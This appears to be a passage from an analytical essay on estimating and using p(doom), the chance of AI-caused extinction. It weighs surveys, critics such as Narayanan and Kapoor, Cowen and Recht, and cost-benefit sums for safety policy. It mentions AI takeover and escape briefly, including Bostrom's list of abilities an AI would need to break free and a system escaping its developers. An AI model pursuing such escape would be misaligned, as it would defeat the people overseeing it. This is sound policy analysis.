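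The survey also included a small experiment that could have helped separate the two explanations. Field randomly gave each person one of four short readings. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. None had a clear effect on people's opinions. This counts slightly against ignorance as the explanation. However, only 87 people got past this part, or about 22 per reading, and a few minutes of reading can't make up for years of missing background.

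Larger and longer studies also give little support to the view that ignorance explains the disagreement. AI Impacts found that researchers who had thought hard about the subject gave estimates similar to, or only slightly higher than, those of other researchers. The sceptics in Rosenberg's study, who were chosen for their scepticism, hardly changed their minds after weeks of reading and argument. Ignorance probably explains why some experts say that we can simply turn AI off, but it doesn't explain why well-informed people still disagree.

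A sceptic could use the same logic to say that people worry about AI because they don't understand the technology, since the more concerned people in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning. Anyone who rejects this explanation as too simple should be equally careful about claiming that sceptics just need to read more.

### The community's defence

Members of the community reply, with good evidence, that they welcome criticism more than almost any other group. Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews of Carlsmith's report, including Thorstad's, and the Future Fund offered prizes for changing its estimates. Readers of Sempere's essay thanked him for it, and several said they shared his doubts.

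Rewarding criticism makes it less likely that the community has ignored a strong objection already in writing. It helps less with objections that nobody has developed because the people who might have done so lost interest. A prize can bring a critic in for a few weeks, but a worried researcher may work on the subject for ten years. Praise for a critic also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, and Carlsmith changed his view only a little after reading the superforecasters' arguments.

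Some members draw confidence from how poor the criticism is. One commenter on Noosphere89's post at first worried that clever people could talk him into believing in AI risk even if it wasn't real. Over four years he read critics' replies and became more convinced that the risk was real, because the critics didn't seem to understand the main points. But *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy* argues that most criticism of any complicated idea is bad, whether or not the idea is true.

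Suppose 95% of criticisms would be bad if the risk were real, and 90% would be bad if it weren't. Each bad criticism then favours the risk being real by only 0.95 to 0.90, or about 1.06 to 1. Ten independent ones would favour it by about 1.7 to 1, but critics often repeat each other, which makes the evidence weaker. A single good criticism would count against the risk by 2 to 1, so finding the best critic is more useful than refuting ten weak ones.

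The community's second defence is that it recognised the danger of Covid early. By early February 2020, some members in Silicon Valley were stocking up on supplies and cancelling gatherings, while share prices were still close to record highs. LessWrong published practical advice that month, and members later helped build a popular calculator for the risk of everyday activities.

*Did LessWrong call covid 19 early* argues that the claim that LessWrong was early to warn about covid is exaggerated. In a poll from 24 to 26 January 2020, 37% of Americans were already very concerned about the virus spreading in their country. On 2 February, well before the first worried posts on LessWrong, the *New York Times* reported that experts thought a pandemic increasingly likely. A timeline in *experts shmexperts* (2020) shows that by 25 January, Imperial College London had estimated that each infected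 person would infect 2.6 others. Some rationalists were ahead of the stock market and much of the press, but not of the epidemiologists.

Covid gives some support to both sides of the argument about modesty, because someone who deferred to the right experts would have done well, while someone who deferred to respectable opinion in general might not have. In *On "armchair epidemiology"* (2020), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson apologised to a friend whom he had failed to warn properly because he was afraid of ridicule. Such fear can suppress a correct warning, and people can use modesty to excuse it.

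The community's record on Covid is weak evidence about its warnings on AI, because a group that raises alarms often will sometimes be right even if its judgement is poor. To judge the community's warnings, we need to count its false alarms, such as Yudkowsky's warning of a nanotechnology war, as well as its successes. Early alarm about Covid also didn't guarantee good judgement later. According to one account from within the effective altruism movement, some members kept up strict precautions after better information had made them unnecessary.

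The third defence is that selection affects critics too. People who work for AI companies earn money from the technology, and many academics would be embarrassed to talk about machines taking over the world. Coxon says that senior people at the companies express more fear in private than to the press. Aaronson's regret shows that fear of ridicule is real, though his example was a virus, not AI. Field's industry respondents were the most likely to say that people overstate the risk, but there seem to have been only 14 of them, and the gap between them and the academics was small.

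Other evidence suggests that a person's employer matters less than this defence implies. LEAP found few differences between people from AI companies, economists and other professionals in their forecasts of AI progress, though it didn't compare how much they feared the technology. Many employees of AI companies, such as Hubinger, also say publicly that the risk is high.

Both filters probably exist, but nobody has measured how strong either is, and there is no reason why they should cancel out. Kokotajlo's objection also applies here. Someone who lowers their estimate to correct for selection within the community is choosing the size of the correction by intuition, and may be ignoring biases in the other direction.

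A better test would be to recruit people without regard to their views on AI and pay them to study the arguments for months. The 21 superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's report came fairly close to this, and their overall estimate of the risk was 1%. But they were chosen for their skill at forecasting, and skilled forecasters may tend to expect things to stay much as they are. Many neuroscientists and machine-learning engineers now dismiss the argument. Running the same exercise with them would show whether they do so because they haven't heard the best case for the risk or because it doesn't persuade them.

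## Whether the risk should be given a number at all

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while worried researchers and superforecasters still disagree about the risk of extinction. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should act on neither group's estimate, because nobody's estimate has a basis solid enough to justify costly laws.

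They object only to basing government policy on these numbers. A gambler doesn't have to explain his odds for the Kentucky Derby, and a company can risk its own money on a hunch. But a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and a belief that reasonable people can reject isn't enough. If two academics announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask how they got that number before passing a law based on it.

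### Cases, theories and guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or a judgement the sceptic has reason to trust.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers. Somebody has to decide which drivers count as similar, but that choice might change the estimate by only a fifth or so. The choice of past cases matters more in politics. In 2015, a forecaster estimating the chance that Greece would leave the euro could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have suggested looking at the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

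A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. There is no comparable theory of AI. Forecasts like Cotra's, which start from the brain's computing power, rest on much shakier assumptions, and even a correct date for AGI would leave open whether people could control it.

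The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates between 0.25% and 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to distinguish from it on a chart. The forecasters' written reasons gave these numbers little support. Some speculated that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, and others that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think months of it made anyone's hunch more credible than a newspaper reader's.

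People might still trust an unexplained judgement if the forecaster had often been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for elections and wars, but they doubt that the skill carries over to extinction. They add that overestimating rare risks barely affects a forecaster's score. If one forecaster knew the exact probability of everything, and a second was just as good except that she never went below 1%, we would need around a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of the first scoring better under logarithmic scoring, or a trillion under the Brier score. The second forecaster could overestimate one-in-a-million dangers ten-thousandfold and still have a superb record.

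Those figures are enormous in large part because the two forecasters in the imagined contest answer different questions, most of which aren't about rare events. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under logarithmic scoring. If every question concerned an event with less than a 1% chance, roughly a thousand would be enough, which a forecasting site could manage. But those questions would be about things like freak weather and sudden resignations, so it would still be doubtful whether the skill carries over to AI.

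Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of the selection and social pressure that troubled Sempere. They add that logarithmic scoring, which sets no limit on the penalty for a wrong forecast of 0%, encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range. This argument is weaker because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, a forecaster scores best by reporting her average probability, which is also the one she should act on, as Ross argued in reply to Bates.

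They favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but they accept using forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects to inform less drastic decisions.

### What words leave out

Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus and used to work at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, such as when they call a risk "negligible". In one exercise, 23 NATO officers assigned widely varying probabilities to the same everyday phrases, so a government that receives a warning in words may not know what it means.

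Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor were baffled, and wrote in their essay that this was about a thousand times too high for the label. They tell the story to show that people misread numbers, but without the number, they and Khan could all have called themselves optimists and never discovered how far apart they were. A commenter on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, pointed out that "extremely unlikely" can mean anything from 2% to 0.0001%. That range is wide enough to change decisions, since a 2% chance of a house fire is worth insuring against and few people insure against a one-in-a-million chance.

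Hickman also thinks numbers help people explain what would change their minds. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Both would be more concerned if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives this a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand if it happened, while the worried person gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

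The sceptic's numbers break the rule on expected updates. A 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand implies a current estimate of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting estimate. The error supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said only that a blackout would be "quite worrying".

Her example of a useful forecast is the invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion before 2023 at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. During the same weeks, some news sites ran headlines saying Russia wouldn't invade. It did on 24 February. The forecast was a success, but she chose the example afterwards, and forecasters had many earlier invasions to learn from and could watch the troops gather. Nobody knows what the equivalent warning signs would be for a takeover by AI, or whether there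 would be any.

Hickman's position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the tone of her reply suggests. She writes that the exact spread of p(doom) estimates matters less to policymakers than identifying what would come before a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasts of things people can observe. The two sides still disagree about whether the extinction estimate itself should influence policy at all. Hickman also asks, fairly, what range of estimates Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies would have to suit.

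### Doubt about restrictions

Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter when it was still called AI Snake Oil, asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, they can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably make things worse. He was willing to accept policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

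The essay contains a partial answer. It examines reasons the risk might be overestimated and sets aside reasons it might be underestimated, because people who want to restrict freedom have to make the case for doing so. This is a reasonable rule about laws, and it can justify leaving AI alone until somebody makes a good enough argument for restricting it. But the rule can't support the claim that restrictions would increase the risk. That claim is a forecast about a technology with no precedent, so it also needs past cases, a theory or a trustworthy judgement. The essay offers none of them, though it promises the argument for later.

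In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a new species. By November 2026 they were starting a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast it transforms society. They want governments to rely on many defences, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

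They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and have begun to test for it. In their first trials, AI agents tried to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected their papers. The team plans to repeat the tests with better models. These tests are much more useful to a government than an argument about whether p(doom) is 1% or 10%, because a change in the results would be an early warning.

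Resilience is a good policy across many estimates of the risk, since hospitals and power grids that can survive a cyberattack are worth having anyway. But it may not be enough at the high end. Someone who expects AI to outpace every human institution within a few years will doubt that better institutions can contain it. Kapoor and his colleagues disagree because they expect slower change, which is also a forecast, though people can check it as AI spreads.

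### Not knowing and being safe

The economist Tyler Cowen distrusts all long-range predictions about AI, including optimistic ones. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), he recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He points out that when printing began, nobody had any real idea that it would help bring about both the scientific revolution and a century of religious wars.

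Cowen also argues that people who keep debating the future will tend to become more pessimistic even if they learn nothing new, because destruction is easier than creation and easier to describe. A story in which everybody dies takes one sentence, while nobody can explain in advance how all the parts of a good future would fit together. He concludes that extinction is a "distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine, and that "we should take the plunge".

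Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by having no idea what it was going to do.

Alexander tries out three better versions of Cowen's argument. One is that people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions, and none has killed everyone. But Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions when an early human species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and says that the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time. (The count is generous, since some of those species may simply have evolved into the next.) Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument, which Cowen doesn't give.

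Another version treats extinction as one of a hundred possible outcomes, and so gives it 1%. This fails because anyone can lengthen the list. The aliens might want to study us, convert us or buy uranium, and each added motive would make the starship seem safer. The last version assumes that a risk is zero until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander compares this to the early days of Covid, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans, although there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

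His own estimate of extinction at the time was 33%. He also says that if you know nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it 50%. This rule has the same problem he found with lists of outcomes. Someone who knew nothing about AI could give 50% each to "AI kills everyone", "AI kills some people" and "AI kills nobody", which can't all be right because they add up to 150%. He is right that ignorance doesn't justify a low estimate, but it can't justify a high one either.

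Alexander is right that Cowen hasn't justified the word "distant". Human extinction includes every scenario that ends that way, so its total probability could be large even if each scenario is improbable. People can also predict an outcome without predicting how it will come about. A commenter on AI as Normal Technology was sure that the chess computer Deep Blue would beat him even though he couldn't predict its moves, but he had the advantage of knowing its record. Others have replied to Cowen that an engineer may know that a reactor design is likely to melt down without knowing how nuclear power will affect world politics.

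Cowen is right that a long argument about an unprecedented technology deserves little confidence, though this objection is stronger against Yudkowsky's 95% than against Alexander's 33%. Cowen is not complacent about the risk, since he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

Alexander's reply also doesn't address Cowen's most interesting argument. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answers that nobody has the choice of staying at home, because the long period of American safety and slow technological change is ending anyway, and people will face upheaval with or without the benefits of AI. This argument concerns what to do under uncertainty and doesn't assume that everything will be fine. But it works only if upheaval with AI isn't much more likely to kill everyone than upheaval without it, so Cowen needs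 at least a rough estimate of the risk. He considers and rejects slowing AI development because he expects that China would then shape the technology and that countries wouldn't cooperate. Those are predictions too, and a radical agnostic shouldn't be very confident in them.

### The criticism of autumn 2026

When Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" became news in September 2026, several writers were less interested in its accuracy than in how such numbers affect the people who hear them.

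Shendruk objects that a percentage makes a guess sound authoritative. A weather forecaster's 10% comes from a method based on physics and long records. Hubinger's 10% sounds the same, but a listener has only Hubinger's judgment to trust. She adds that combining many such guesses only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number".

This is a good description of how the number affects an audience, but she overstates the evidence when she says that studies show experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. Specialists did better than other well-informed people at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and the XPT's AI experts predicted progress in AI better than its superforecasters did. However, this record doesn't include forecasts of extinction, and that is enough to support her argument.

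Shendruk also thinks that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by distracting people from harm that is already happening. She points to a public database of more than 1,600 incidents. In one, a driverless car struck a child, and in another, a fraud used faked video of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Such harms deserve attention whatever p(doom) is. But a claim can benefit companies and still be true, and several of the most worried people, such as Yudkowsky, want the companies to stop.

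Harford asks why people exchange these numbers. Some predictions are small talk, like guessing who will win the Champions League, while others are meant to attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, had no great success with his Newtonian methods but did very well by advertising the predictions that came true. A prediction can also protect the person who makes it. Harford retells the story of an astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to execute after he alarmed the king by correctly predicting a death at court. Asked first to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king, which gave Louis a reason to spare him.

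Some forecasts are meant to help people make decisions, but Harford warns that even accurate ones can fail to do so. A large maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The figures may have been perfectly accurate, but the planners hadn't considered whether customers would want mainframes or laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government could know for certain that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 10% and still not know whether to worry more about terrorists with a chatbot or about a system escaping its developers. To decide, it would need the steps behind the number, and that is a good reason to ask forecasters for them.

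Recht, who teaches a course at Berkeley on the history of forecasting, is the most hostile of the three. He thinks charts and simulations give old apocalyptic fears an "illusory objectivity". He borrows the phrase "technologies of hubris" from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics. She complains that once experts turn a political question into a technical one, people who can't do the calculation lose their say in it. Recht also cites Daniel Sarewitz, who argues that more research rarely settles such disputes, because scientists who want to disagree can always find something new to argue about. The XPT fits that description well, since four months of argument left the two sides about as far apart as before.

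Jasanoff's complaint is strong against anyone who treats a 10% estimate as settling what to do. At best, voters can learn from an estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but not what risk is worth taking for cheaper medicine or a richer economy, and safety researchers have no special right to decide that. But withholding the estimate wouldn't give voters more of a say, because company executives would still have private estimates and act on them.

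Recht argues that many forecasts of AI progress are company plans. He writes of scenarios like AI 2027, "They are design documents, not forecasts." In his account, forecasters talk to engineers and listen to executives, then get credit for foresight when companies with trillions of dollars carry out their stated plans. *The Reverent in the Right* (Recht, 2026) notes that automating programming was part of Anthropic's pitch to investors in 2021. Recht traces these plans back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which lists six abilities an AI would need to break free, including hacking, social manipulation and technological research. He thinks the companies are working through that list.

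If Recht is right, AI 2027's good record on coding partly reflects careful attention to what companies were planning. That makes the record less impressive, but it still counts for something, because ambitious plans usually fail. Yudkowsky's institute had a plan for superhuman AI by 2010, and Musk has had one nearly every year. Recht concedes that none of the critics he admires expected automated coding to work so well. His point also applies only to the early part of the scenario. Companies do plan to build very capable AI, but he offers little evidence for his claim that they want it to rule the Earth, even if that means killing us. If they don't want to lose control, the forecast that they will lose it doesn't describe their plans.

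Still, as Recht points out, a bare probability doesn't show that the risk from AI, unlike the chance of rain, depends on decisions that particular people are making now.

### Giving a range

Many people try to be honest about their uncertainty by giving a range. Shendruk lists Amodei at 10–25% and Musk at 10–30%.

A range can show how well a risk is understood, which a single number can't. In a short post, Ben Garfinkel observed that the risks the existential risk community fears most tend to be the hardest to analyse. When someone first hears about a possible threat to humanity, it can be reasonable to give it a probability of something like 10%. If such first guesses are well calibrated, thorough study should eventually rule out about nine in ten of these threats. But a threat that nobody knows how to study will stay at 10% because people have learned so little about it, while another might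 be at 10% after years of research.

Suppose two bags each hold a hundred balls. The first has ten red balls, and the second has either two or eighteen, with equal probability. The chance of drawing red is 10% from either bag, so anyone betting on a single draw should treat them alike. Now someone draws a red ball from each bag and puts it back. The chance of drawing red from the first bag is still 10%, but for the second it rises to 16.4%. It is therefore useful to say "10%, but it could easily be 2% or 18%", because listeners then know that a little evidence should move the estimate a lot. The uncertainty also gives a government a reason to fund research and to prefer measures it can reverse.

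But people rarely explain what their ranges mean. Amodei's 10–25% could cover the answers he gives on different days, the results of different assumptions, or his colleagues' views. A range can also be so wide that nobody could show it to be wrong, such as the "more than 0%" that Shendruk lists for Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI.

A range does not remove the need to choose a number either. A government that prepares for the top of the AI experts' range of 0.25% to 12% is in effect using 12%. It can avoid the choice only if the same policy is right at both ends.

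### When the number changes the decision

Whether the same policy is right at both ends of the range depends on the policy. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction but sacrifice a thousandth of everything at stake. If the risk is r, the measure saves 0.1 × r of what is at stake and loses 0.001 of it, so it is worthwhile only if r is above 1%.

At the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, the measure costs more than twice what it saves. It saves three times its cost at the AI experts' 3%, and twenty times at the 20% given by Rosenberg's worried participants (for a slightly broader catastrophe). The superforecasters should therefore oppose the measure, while the experts and the worried participants should both support it, even though their estimates differ by a factor of nearly seven.

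The table shows how this changes with the price. Each measure removes a tenth of the risk.

| Cost, as a share of what is at stake | Worth it if the risk is above | At 0.38% | At 3% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | no | yes | yes |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | no | no | yes |
| 1 in 20 | 50% | no | no | no |

Hickman's question therefore has a separate answer for each policy. The cheapest measure is worthwhile at any estimate above 0.1%, so people can support it without agreeing on p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor set a stricter test, that a policy should help "even if the risk is negligible." Such a policy must have other benefits that justify its cost, which rules out anything bought purely as insurance, such as a smoke alarm for a house that is very unlikely to burn down.

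The mathematician Tim Gowers (2026) describes a calculation that seems to avoid p(doom) altogether. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, he explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. He doesn't know how worried to be, but if the mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, or a thousandth of everyone alive.

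Whether a 0.1% reduction is plausible still depends on an estimate of the risk, because Gowers means a tenth of a percentage point, and a measure can't remove more risk than there is. If the risk is 20%, the mathematicians have to remove one part in 200 of it, which sounds possible. If it is 0.38%, they have to remove more than a quarter of it, which would be an astonishing achievement for one institute. If it is one in a million, they can't do it, because the whole risk is smaller than 0.1%.

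Any estimate of how much a measure would reduce the risk is also a guess, and often a worse one than the estimate of the risk itself. Some measures could backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on AI would. Suppose the measure that costs a thousandth has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth. On average it cuts the risk by a fiftieth, so it is worth taking only if the risk is above 5%, and the AI experts at 3% should now vote against it.

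The benefits lost by restricting AI are uncertain too, and one commenter on AI as Normal Technology complained that the debate leaves them out. If slower progress delays a cure for a common disease, the calculation should include the people who die waiting for it.

If we count everyone who might ever live, the value at risk is so vast that almost any safety measure is worth its cost, however small the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. They are right to distrust a calculation that gives the same answer whatever the evidence. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on it, because he thinks the risk is very high. Even a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive would be alarming without counting future generations.

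The simple sum also requires r to be the risk if nobody adopts the measure. Forecasters seldom make clear whether their estimates assume this. Another commenter on the newsletter gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. People would try hard to deflect it, so the chance that it kills us might be low. It would be absurd to cite that low chance as a reason not to deflect it.

Something similar can happen with AI. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's steps gave a low estimate partly because they expected people to notice the danger and fix it. If a government did nothing because of their estimate, it would remove one of the reasons for it. The commenter thought this made p(doom) useless, because companies make AI more controllable as a normal part of improving their products and nobody can say what "doing nothing" would look like. That is too pessimistic, because forecasters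 could give two estimates, one for a world with a particular law and one for a world without it. A government needs to know the difference between them, but hardly any published estimates come in that form.

Finally, the sum doesn't account for who gains and who loses. A ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download and modify would burden mainly the people and companies who use them, while any reduction in the risk would benefit everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a public justification is strongest here, because a government could believe that the risk was 20% and still owe those users an explanation of why they should bear this burden.
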